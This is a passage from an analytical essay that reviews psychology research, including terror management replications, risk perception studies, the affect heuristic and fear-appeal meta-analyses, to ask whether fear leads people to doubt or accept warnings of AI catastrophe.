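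Their own experiment, with 128 students in Barcelona, found almost no effect. The average ratings of the essay were 5.84 after writing about death and 5.67 after writing about dental pain, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. In the original comparison, which involved only 20 people, those who wrote about death rated the essay 1.13 standard deviations higher. Reviewers suggested that Spanish students might care less about human uniqueness than Americans do, or fear death less. The researchers thought this unlikely, since their students rated the essay about as highly as the American comparison group had. But their experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its data were compatible with one of up to 0.44 standard deviations.

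*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) is a much larger project and harder to dismiss. It repeated a 1994 experiment by the theory's founders with 2,220 participants at 21 laboratories. Americans wrote about their own death or another topic, then judged one writer who had praised the United States and another who had criticized it. In the 1994 experiment, thinking about death increased people's preference for the patriotic writer.

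The researchers also tested whether expert advice would help. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, without asking any experts. The rest followed a procedure that included advice and informal tips from several of the original authors. Neither group found the effect. Across the whole project, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

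One objection is that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors said that they would not have run the study then. In a post about the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) accepted that reminders of death might affect worldview defence only in certain political climates. The objection is reasonable for essays for and against America, but if the effect depends so heavily on the political moment, it does not explain well why people in many countries have doubted AI catastrophe for years.

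The result could also depend on which laboratories and participants are included. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* reanalysed the data under many different inclusion rules and starting assumptions. Most of these analyses gave positive evidence against an effect, which is stronger than failing to find one.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also failed to replicate the effect. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, they pooled the results of their attempts and found that the average effect did not differ reliably from zero. They couldn't tell whether the cause was their methods, the limits of recruiting people online, or social and cultural change.

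The first step of the theory, that writing about death brings death to mind, has held up better, though the effect is small. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries wrote about death or dental pain and then completed word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the 25 fragments could become words about death, and students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way than students who had written about dental pain.

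Rife and colleagues found that thoughts of death were strongest immediately after students wrote about death and weaker after they had also read an article about a renovated hotel. The theory's founders had argued the opposite, that people suppress such thoughts at first and that the thoughts return later. People might simply be thinking about whatever they have just written about, whether or not it is death. The results should be read with caution because data collection began in spring 2020, when the pandemic may have put death on everyone's mind.

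### What would an effect of r = .18 look like?

The largest review of this research is *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), which covers between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Chen and colleagues used several methods to detect and correct for selective publication. Some methods indicated a real effect, while another put the average effect slightly below zero. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects but that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised researchers planning replications to assume an effect of r = .18, about half of what Burke and colleagues had found.

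A correlation of 0 would mean that reminders of death make no difference, and 1 would mean that they fully determine how people respond. At r = .18, the reminders account for about 3% of the variation in responses. If one person were picked at random from the group that wrote about death and another from the group that wrote about dental pain, the person who wrote about death would show the stronger worldview defence about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

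Past experiments averaged about 28 people per group, which gives roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of this size. Chen and colleagues recommend 200 per group, which would raise the chance to about 95% if their figure is right.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks even this is too generous. In *R.I.P Terror Management*, on his blog Replication Index, he argues that the methods that correct for selective publication mostly agree with one another. From the pattern of published results, he estimates that about 11% of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have given a statistically significant result. The true figure could be as low as 5%, which is what researchers would get by chance if no effect existed. Schimmack says nobody can rule out that every finding is false, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they all are. He makes an exception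 for 15 studies with extremely strong results. These might be worth following up, but their results could also come from mistakes or fraud.

Chen and colleagues point out that studies published after psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011 look sounder. Schimmack found no clear improvement after accounting for those studies' larger samples.

This research gives little support to the charge even if Chen and colleagues are right. An effect of r = .18 might tip someone who was undecided, but it could hardly explain why a person confidently rejects a claim that the evidence supports. The figure may also be too high for the classic experiment on patriotism, since it corresponds to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice the upper limit in Many Labs 4. Defenders of the charge could point out that writing about death for a few minutes is nothing like living for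 years with the thought that everyone may die, but that difference also means they can't use the laboratory results as evidence.

### Experiments about the end of the world

A few researchers have tested how people respond to extinction itself. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, gave people an article predicting the end of humanity. In two studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who didn't. We would expect this if fear caused part of the resistance, because someone who expects to go to heaven has less to lose. But at least the first study compared people who already held different beliefs. PsyPost describes it as a test of the correlation between belief in a soul and acceptance of the scenario. People who believe in souls may have resisted less because their religion teaches that the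 world will end.

Three further studies avoid some of this difficulty. When Lifshin and colleagues had people think about symbolic immortality, those who believed in a soul became more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. This is probably the closest terror management research has come to supporting the charge, since thinking about what might outlive them seems to have made people less willing to accept extinction. But the effect appeared in believers, who had been less resistant to begin with, and it needs to be repeated on a larger scale before anyone can rely on it.

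How people respond to reminders of death may depend on their worldview. In one experiment, such reminders strengthened apocalyptic beliefs among people high in religious fundamentalism and weakened them among people low in it. If the same pattern held for AI, fear would make some people more likely to believe in human extinction and others less likely.

In *Apocalypse Now*, Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) tested how thoughts of extinction affect worldview defence. They showed people an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video, and combined the videos with reminders of death. Thoughts of death came to mind most readily in people who watched the apocalyptic video and were also reminded of death, yet these people defended their worldviews less. Rihs and colleagues suggest that people have less reason to defend their culture when they are thinking about its end, because it can't then offer them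 symbolic immortality.

If Rihs and colleagues are right, extinction differs from personal death in more than scale, and people may respond to it by giving up on their culture's comforting beliefs, which sounds more like demoralization than denial. They also read the increase in thoughts of death as a sign of stronger direct defences, which would fit the charge of denial better. But thinking about death is different from denying the danger, and a person could defend her culture less without thinking extinction any less likely.

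In 2019, Wolfe and Tubi applied terror management theory to climate change, where the direction of the effect is just as uncertain. A warning about lethal heat could lead an environmentalist to cut her emissions further but lead a man who takes pride in his truck to drive it more. Beliefs about who controls the outcome may matter too. *Apocalypse now*, from the UCI School of Social Ecology, describes a survey by a researcher named Billet. People who thought humans were bringing about an imminent end of the world saw greater risks and supported more extreme action, while those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

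No published experiment seems to have reminded people of death and then measured whether they believe in AI catastrophe. The nearest work includes *God or the Machine?*, which reports surveys of 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious people in the United States. The researchers looked for links between religiosity and negative attitudes to AI, including anxiety about it, but these surveys can't show what a reminder of death would do. Emslie lists "mortality avoidance" among the barriers to public concern, but without experimental evidence it is still a conjecture about AI.

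Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could ask people how much faith they have in technological progress, have some write about death and others about dental pain, give everyone the same article about AI, and then ask for the probability that AI will kill or disempower humanity. Lower probabilities from the people who wrote about death would support the charge that fear makes people disbelieve in the danger. If writing about death lowered the probabilities given only by people with great faith in progress, and raised those given by people already worried about AI, the result would support terror management theory. But it would support the reverse charge, that fear makes people believe in the danger, just as much.

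## When does fear make a danger seem greater?

Most research on how people judge hazards suggests that fear makes a danger seem greater. People rate the things they dread as riskier than death counts suggest, and in experiments frightened people tend to estimate risks as higher than angry people do. If fear worked this way for AI, the people most frightened by the idea of extinction would be the most inclined to believe in it. But many of these studies asked how risky something is rather than how likely it is to happen. Extinction by AI may also be too abstract to frighten people much.

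### Nuclear power and cars

In the 1970s, many engineers couldn't understand why the public put up with cars but objected to nuclear power, which killed far fewer people. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues looked for an explanation in the qualities of the hazards. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power.

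Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans and nearly the same instructions. Some participants scored the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Others scored benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well science understands the risk, how well the people exposed understand it, whether skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

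Answers on many of these scales rise and fall together. Factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping measures that vary together, reduced the nine scales to two factors. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if it seems catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and frightening at a gut level. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it seems new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. In 1978, ratings of dread were about as closely tied to one factor as to the other, but the division became clearer in later studies.

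In the repeat study, nuclear power scored 64 for risk, second only to handguns at 77, while motor vehicles scored 50. Nuclear power had become much more familiar since 1978, falling to tenth place on unknown risk, but participants rated it the most dreaded of the 30 items, the least controllable and the most likely to be fatal if something went wrong.

In Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, higher than League members, who ranked them 22nd. The experts' ratings roughly followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year. Slovic's *The perception gap* (2012) describes the same disagreement over radiation decades later and includes trust among the reasons for it.

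People who dread a danger may rate it as very risky because the worst outcome would be so bad, even if they think that outcome is unlikely. In a study that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1979, members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items, but gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They apparently rated it so risky because they thought a very bad year could kill enormous numbers of people. Similarly, someone could call AI extremely risky while putting the chance of extinction at 1%.

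The ratings also can't show whether people think nuclear power is risky because they dread it, or dread it because they think it is risky.

### Generative AI is dreaded and unfamiliar

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, used the same method with 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) and six other digital hazards, including malware and identity theft. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk, yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven.

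Fox-Glassman and Weber's data suggest how a dreaded hazard could get a low risk rating. The average item in their study scored 35.3 for risk. Each unit of dread added about 4.4 points, but each unit on the unknown factor subtracted about 4.5. A hazard three units above average on both would therefore score about 35.3 + 13.1 − 13.4 = 35.0, almost exactly the average. Handguns and smoking, by contrast, scored high partly because people know how they kill.

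This is only a rough illustration, because the effect of unfamiliarity is much less well established than the link between dread and perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed all nine scales separately, people rated newer hazards as riskier, but gave lower risk ratings to hazards that the people exposed did not understand. With only 30 items and nine overlapping scales, neither estimate is very secure. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. They found one broad dimension, much like dread, that correlated strongly with perceived risk (r = .82), but they could not cleanly reproduce the unknown factor.

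The Italian workers were also thinking about chatbots and image generators, and may not have considered extinction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) offers a closer comparison, using a survey of American voters and AI experts. Both groups rated existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilization, as less likely than other AI risks but more severe. Voters thought these dangers more likely than the experts did, just as the public is more worried than specialists about nuclear power. The experts may know more, or they may be complacent.

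### Judging a technology by how it feels

Researchers use the word "affect" for a feeling that something is good or bad. According to *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), people often use this feeling to judge how risky or useful a technology is, because doing so is easier than weighing up what they know. People who like mobile phones will then tend to rate them as both useful and safe, while those who dislike them will tend to rate them as useless and dangerous.

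Useful technologies can be very dangerous, but a technology that is dangerous and useless is unlikely to survive for long, so risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Yet people usually judge technologies they see as riskier to be less beneficial, and Finucane and colleagues thought a single feeling was behind both judgments.

To test this, they had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items on a computer. Half could take as long as they liked. The other half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The researchers expected the hurried students to rely more on their feelings because they had less time to think.

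For each item, the researchers then calculated the correlation between students' ratings of risk and benefit, where −1 would mean that the two ratings were perfect opposites. The average was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcohol, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. But when the researchers calculated the correlation across items for each student, the difference between the groups was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33, after they left out two extreme items) and could plausibly have been due to chance.

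In their other experiment, participants read a passage about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low. Information about one affected judgments of the other. For example, people who read that a technology was very beneficial came to see it as less risky, though the passage contained nothing about safety.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Most of the results held up. Telling people that a technology was risky made them think it was less beneficial, and telling them it was beneficial made them think it was less risky. The exception was that telling them its benefits were low did not make it seem riskier.

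Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People might reason their way to the same answers. Someone asked about the risk of nuclear power might answer a slightly different question, such as whether it is worth having, and a passage about its benefits would sensibly change that answer. Fox-Glassman and Weber had different people rate risk and benefit, so no one person's overall opinion could affect both ratings, and they found no relationship between average risk and average benefit.

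If the affect heuristic is real, it gives a different emotional explanation for doubts about AI catastrophe. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day may judge AI safe because it feels pleasant and useful. That would be a bias, but not one caused by fear. To a campaigner, it would look much like denial, because the person would dismiss the argument and keep using the chatbot. Frightening the person would help tell the two apart. Fear should weaken the doubt if good feelings caused it, but strengthen it if the person disbelieves in order to escape fear.

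### Feelings that ignore the odds

George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgment of it. Judgment depends mostly on how likely and how bad the outcome is, while feelings depend more on how vividly people can picture it and how soon it might happen. When the two conflict, people often act on their feelings. Someone afraid of flying, for example, may drive even though they know flying is safer.

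This helps explain why Priya feels nothing even though she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 15%. Nothing about the danger is close or vivid enough to frighten her, so she doesn't need a defence against fear to stay calm.

Feelings may also respond to the mere possibility of a bad outcome. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people in 2001 what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. People typically offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, they offered $7 and $10, so a risk 99 times as large raised the price by less than half. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect". He argues that when strong emotions are involved, people focus on the bad outcome and demand protection from it with little regard for its likelihood.

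If probability neglect applies to AI, a person who could vividly imagine extinction might be about as alarmed by a 0.4% chance as by a 10% chance. That alarm could make the person support strict regulation without changing their estimate of the chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee told their participants that the chance was 1%, and the participants were still willing to pay a lot to avoid it.

### Fear and anger

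Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested the effect of feelings on estimates more directly in 1983. Some participants read a newspaper-style story about one person's death before estimating how many people died each year from various causes. They gave higher estimates than people who had not read it, although the story contained no information about how common any cause was. The effect was about as large for causes unrelated to the story, so a sad story about a death from leukaemia also made accidents seem more common. A cheerful story lowered the estimates.

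Johnson and Tversky's results suggested that any bad mood makes the world seem more dangerous, but Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) showed that the kind of bad mood matters. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave optimistic ones, much as happy people did. Lerner and Keltner proposed that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and that people carry these impressions over to other judgments.

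Lerner and three colleagues then ran an experiment on a national sample of 973 Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks. Participants they had made fearful gave higher estimates of the risks of terrorism than those they had made angry. This is closer to the AI question than a study of mood, because participants feared the same kind of danger they were judging. But the researchers produced fear with news about anthrax in the post, and anger with news of people celebrating the attacks. The fearful group had therefore just read about a terrorist threat. Part of the difference may come from what they learned, and part from anger lowering the other group's estimates.

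In 2020, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute combined 136 results from 68 samples, with 9,544 participants. On average, fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking, at r = .22, a little larger than the r = .18 that Chen and colleagues recommend assuming for reminders of death. The results varied widely, though. The review also mixed experiments that induced fear with studies that compared anxious people with calmer ones, and anxious people may expect the worst for reasons other than fear.

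Anger might also affect how people judge the danger from AI. Someone who decides that the talk of extinction is a trick by technology companies to sell their products may get angry, and the anger might then make the danger seem smaller. An emotion could produce disbelief this way without any fear, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

### The roads after September 11

The best-known estimate of dread's effect outside the laboratory concerns driving. In the months after September 11, Americans flew less. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each of the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same month in the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 extra people had died on the roads because they avoided flying, more than the roughly 250 passengers and crew whom the hijackers killed on the four planes. He later extended the calculation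 to a full year and estimated about 1,500 deaths.

Other researchers also found extra deaths but disagreed about the number and the cause. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001. Su and colleagues (2009) argued that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, where police also recorded more offences involving alcohol and drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse, in which case the deaths would be weak evidence that people had switched from planes to cars.

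Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis. Traffic deaths rose most where driving had increased most. Closeness to New York helped to predict the increase in driving, but the ease of driving in a state, measured by its number of highways and cars, predicted it better. This supports the idea that people switched to driving, but it also suggests that fear affected behaviour mainly when people had a convenient alternative.

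None of these studies measured how likely people thought another hijacking was. Some people may have avoided planes because the new security checks took so long, and others may have thought flying was safe but found it unbearable. Those who thought flying had become more dangerous weren't necessarily irrational, since nobody knew in October 2001 whether more attacks would follow. The road deaths are good evidence that fear can change what people do, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they believed.

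### Eight billion deaths and no picture

People's feelings don't seem to grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so human extinction may not be the prospect that frightens them most. In a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people judged programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water. They valued a programme more when the refugees' camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seemed to respond to the share of the camp that the programme would save.

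Slovic argues that each additional death adds less to what people feel, and that beyond a certain point the feeling may even fade. He calls this "psychic numbing", a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used for how Hiroshima survivors shut off their emotions. In Slovic's version, the painful feeling never grows strong enough for people to need to defend themselves against it.

A well-known study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) seemed to support Slovic's view. People gave charity an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about one hungry girl, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier and colleagues found no such difference in a larger replication in 2023. People may still be insensitive to large numbers, but it is less clear that a single victim moves them more than many victims do.

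AI catastrophe also lacks the images that make other dangers frightening. According to Newswise, a study by Emir Efendić found that people who had to think of more cases of a hazard gave higher estimates of how many people it kills, and that recalling the cases also affected their feelings. Americans who worried about nuclear power in 1978 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and Americans who avoided flying in 2001 had watched the World Trade Center towers fall. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, though some people can recall films about one. The University of Zurich reports that participants in a study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi worried more about immediate harms from AI, such as losing their jobs, than about a future threat to humanity. This could be because extinction is too abstract to stir much feeling, but it could equally be because people think it unlikely.

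What people say about a dreadful, unfamiliar and abstract hazard may depend on how the subject comes up. Almost anyone asked to rate extinction by AI on a scale of dread would choose a high number, because it would obviously be terrible, but the same person may go for months without feeling any dread about it. A high score on a questionnaire therefore doesn't show that someone is afraid enough to believe more strongly in the danger, or afraid enough to deny it.

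### When would fear win over hope?

People in the shock experiment by Engelmann and colleagues leaned towards the comforting answer, while Lerner's frightened Americans favoured the alarming one. The source of the fear may partly explain this difference, as well as Garrett's results on bad news. Unlike people waiting for a shock, Johnson and Tversky's readers were upset about a stranger's death and then judged other dangers, so believing that fewer people die in accidents would have done little to comfort them.

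But the source of the fear can't be the whole explanation. The Americans who read about anthrax were frightened of terrorism, and they gave higher estimates of its risks. If people respond to fear with wishful thinking, they should have wanted to believe they were safe.

The two groups also differed in what they already knew. People in Amsterdam knew the odds of a shock, so they learned nothing new about the danger from their fear. Nobody could tell the Americans the chance of another attack, so their own fear may have seemed like one of the few clues they had. People who try to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe are in much the same position, which is a reason to expect fear to raise their estimates.

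Clear evidence weakened wishful thinking in the laboratory. It should also weaken fear's tendency to raise estimates of danger, because someone with good accident statistics has less need to rely on their feelings. The evidence about AI catastrophe is poor enough to leave room for both biases, so fear could plausibly have a large effect on belief, but we can't tell from this whether it would raise or lower it.

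Whether people can act on the danger may also matter. After September 11, a frightened person could drive instead of flying, or open letters with more care, and underestimating the danger might have been a harmful mistake. People in Amsterdam could do nothing about the shocks. Most people can do very little about AI, so in this respect their situation also favours wishful thinking.

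## Do frightening warnings make people reject the message?

In health campaigns, a frightening message usually persuades people slightly more than a mild one. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested hundreds of "fear appeals", messages that try to persuade by describing a threat, on subjects such as smoking, drink-driving and cancer. They have also tested whether it helps to tell people what they can do about the threat, which matters here because most people can do little about the threat from AI. But they have mostly measured whether people take precautions, or intend to, and seldom whether people believe the danger exists. Some experiments with messages about climate change did measure belief. In two small ones, dire warnings made some people more doubtful, but a test in 63 countries found no such effect on average.

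### A talk about teeth

In 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave students at a Connecticut high school one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene. The most frightening talk showed diseased mouths and warned that neglected teeth could lead to paralysis or blindness. The mildest dealt mainly with cavities. A fourth group heard a talk about the human eye instead.

A week later, the researchers asked the students how they were cleaning their teeth. In each group, they subtracted the share of students who had moved away from the recommended method from the share who had moved towards it. The difference was 36 percentage points after the mildest talk, 22 after the middle one, 8 after the most frightening one and zero in the group that heard about eyes. The most frightening talk therefore worked less well than the other two, but it didn't put students off the advice.

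Janis and Feshbach thought the frightened students had defended themselves against the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three reactions they identified. People may stop thinking about the topic, turn against the speaker and reject the arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat. Only some of these reactions involve disbelief.

Other researchers took the dental study to mean that moderate fear persuades best. Psychologists gave up this idea in the 1970s for lack of evidence, according to *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), an abridged French version of a review the pair published in 2000. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) later tested the idea on 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, and found no evidence that the most frightening messages did worse than moderate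 ones.

### Threat first, then efficacy

In 1970, the psychologist Howard Leventhal suggested that people who receive a frightening message may try to control the danger or try to control their fear. He couldn't say what decides between the two. Kim Witte proposed an answer in 1992 with her "extended parallel process model", which Allen and Witte describe in these steps:

1. The person judges how serious the threat is and how vulnerable they are to it. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message.
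2. If the threat seems serious and likely, the person becomes frightened and considers what the message recommends. They ask whether it would work ("response efficacy") and whether they could do it ("self-efficacy").
3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the person tries to control the danger, usually by following the advice.
4. If the answer to either question is no, the person tries to control the fear. They may deny the danger, put it out of their mind, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them and ignore the message.

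Suppose Helen, a nurse, reads an article claiming that AI may kill everyone within ten years. If the argument seems far-fetched to her, she will probably turn the page without feeling afraid. If it seems plausible, she will probably become frightened and look for a remedy. The article recommends an international treaty to halt work on the most powerful systems. Helen thinks a treaty might well succeed, but she has no idea how a nurse could bring one about. A warning about skin cancer would have told her to buy sunscreen, but she has nothing comparable to do about AI. She is therefore likely to try to control her fear, perhaps by deciding that the experts are exaggerating or by avoiding the news.

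This is close to the charge that people disbelieve in AI catastrophe out of fear, but in Witte's model people become frightened because they find the threat credible. People in denial are therefore retreating from a belief they had at least begun to form. Someone who thought the argument was weak from the start never began to form that belief, though they would say much the same thing to a campaigner. The model suggests that a convincing account of something Helen could do should make her more willing to accept the danger if she is in denial, but should make no difference if she simply finds the argument weak.

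Allen and Witte's example of denial is a person who says that skin cancer won't happen to them. Extinction would endanger everyone, so Helen could deny her own danger only by rejecting the forecast itself.

Witte's model also has some simple arithmetic. The two parts of the threat add together, the two kinds of efficacy add together, and threat and efficacy multiply. As a rough formula:

motivation to control the danger = (severity + vulnerability) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy)

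Suppose Helen scores each item from 0 to 10. If she gives severity 10, vulnerability 6 and both kinds of efficacy 0, her motivation is 16 × 0 = 0, and a scarier article wouldn't raise it. But if she gives the treaty 8 for response efficacy and self-efficacy stays at 0, her motivation is 16 × 8 = 128 out of a possible 400. That seems too high for someone who thinks she can do nothing. The formula suits sunscreen better than AI, because most people who think sunscreen works can buy it.

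### How well do fear appeals work?

The best overall evidence comes from three reviews that combined the results of earlier studies. Allen and Witte covered more than 100 articles. Tannenbaum and colleagues covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only six experiments, because they required each one to vary threat and efficacy independently and to measure what people did afterwards.

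| Review | Evidence | Effect of a more frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | r = .14 on attitudes, .11 on intentions, .15 on behaviour |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | 0.31 standard deviations on behaviour when efficacy was high; no reliable effect when it was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined |

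The two larger reviews have very similar results, since a correlation of .14 corresponds to a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who received the more frightening message would be more persuaded about 58% of the time.

None of the reviews supports the idea that frightening people generally backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues write of fear appeals that "there are no identified circumstances under which they backfire". Messages without efficacy information were less persuasive than messages with it, but they still didn't push people away from the advice. Allen and Witte found that when efficacy was low, high-threat messages persuaded people more than low-threat messages did, contrary to what they expected from Witte's model. They still warned campaigners that a fear appeal without useful advice could backfire, although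 their own results showed no negative effects.

Peters and his co-authors are less optimistic about fear appeals. So are Ruiter and colleagues, who conclude in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014) that telling people how to cope matters more than describing the threat. But the dispute is mostly about whether a frightening message with no remedy works a little or not at all.

Frightening warnings have sometimes failed in ways that the averages don't show. The worst result in the list that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled comes from a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts. Smokers who saw the more frightening material about lung cancer were much less likely to get a chest X-ray, by 1.57 standard deviations. But there were only 52 smokers, and a smoker could have avoided the X-ray because he believed it might find cancer, rather than because he denied the danger.

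Allen and Witte also found that stronger fear appeals produced more defensive reactions (r = .20), an effect slightly larger than the one on attitudes. Weaker efficacy messages produced slightly more defensive reactions too (r = −.11 between efficacy and defensiveness). So Witte was probably right that frightening people makes some of them defensive. But "defensive reactions" include avoidance and resentment of the speaker as well as denial, so the combined figure doesn't measure how many people stopped believing in the danger.

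These studies may also overstate how well a message without a remedy would work for AI. Allen and Witte point out that when a message doesn't mention efficacy, people fall back on their past experience and existing beliefs. A poster that doesn't mention efficacy still tells smokers to quit, and smokers know people who have quit, but Helen has no experience of stopping a superhuman AI. People don't necessarily feel helpless when a message leaves out efficacy, so the success of such messages doesn't show how people respond to a danger they think nobody like them can prevent.

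### Persuaded of what?

The large reviews provide little evidence about whether people believe in a danger. The studies they cover measured attitudes by asking, for instance, whether a recommended behaviour was wise or foolish, and intentions by asking whether people planned to stop tanning or to learn how to examine their breasts. A smoker who was certain that smoking kills but had no plans to stop would count as unpersuaded in these studies. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review included a direct measure of fear.

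Some of the results are closer to measures of belief, and they mostly suggest that frightening warnings don't cause denial. According to *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), the English original of Allen and Witte's review, strong fear appeals lead people to see a threat as more severe and themselves as more susceptible to it. Messages written to make a threat sound more severe increased its perceived severity (r = .44), and messages that stressed people's vulnerability increased their sense of vulnerability (r = .30). These effects aren't due to fear alone, because the stronger messages also told people that the danger was greater. But if people generally responded to alarming claims by denying them, the effects should have been much weaker or reversed.

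People can also resist a warning and still be moved by it. In a 1992 experiment by Liberman and Chaiken on the health risks of coffee, people scrutinized the alarming information but not the reassuring information, especially if the risk applied to them. Kunda found the same double standard among women who consumed a lot of caffeine. Yet the more threatening message still strengthened people's intentions to follow the advice by 0.35 standard deviations, whether or not the risk applied to them, so motivated reasoning seems to have reduced the message's effect without eliminating it.

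Of the 248 samples, 89 received messages that used the word "death", which also allowed a test of terror management theory. According to the theory, people first defend themselves directly against the thought of death, so these messages should work better after a delay. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for this, or for the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and bear on people's self-esteem. If warnings of death made people reject what they read, we might have expected some sign of it here.

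How much people already know about a danger may matter more than how frightening the warning is. In 1974, Smart and Fejer tested warnings about marijuana and about a drug they had invented. The more frightening warnings about marijuana had little effect on users' or non-users' intentions. The more frightening warning about the invented drug had a very large effect, 1.66 standard deviations. People had no habit of using the invented drug to defend, and no friends who had taken it without harm. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe either, but many people have had good experiences with chatbots that may make them doubt the warning.

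People's responses may also depend on who is in danger. In a small experiment by Powell in 1965, men moved away from a message's advice when it described a danger to them, and towards the advice when the danger was to their families. A danger to the nation had almost no effect. Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, some people who would reject a warning about AI that dwells on their own deaths could be persuaded by one that mentions their children.

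Frightening images backfired in a vaccine study by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. Seeing children with diseases that vaccines prevent strengthened people's false belief that vaccines cause autism. They came to believe more strongly in a danger that the message hadn't mentioned. This looks more like the experiment by Johnson and Tversky, in which a sad story about one cause of death made others seem more common, than like denial. Such backfires also seem to be unusual. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccination and encouraged people to look for information. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference.

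### Dire warnings and a just world

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, tested whether a frightening message can make people doubt that a danger is real. They started from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just, so that people get roughly what they deserve. They argued that dire warnings about climate change contradict this belief, because climate change threatens children who did nothing to cause it, and that people can protect the belief by doubting the warnings.

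Their first experiment involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the researchers first measured the students' political attitudes, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. Each student then read a news article about global warming. Half the articles ended with its apocalyptic consequences, and half with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions.

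The dire article made students with stronger just-world beliefs more sceptical, according to a summary that Blackman (2011) quotes. The hopeful article made students less sceptical regardless of how strongly they held those beliefs.

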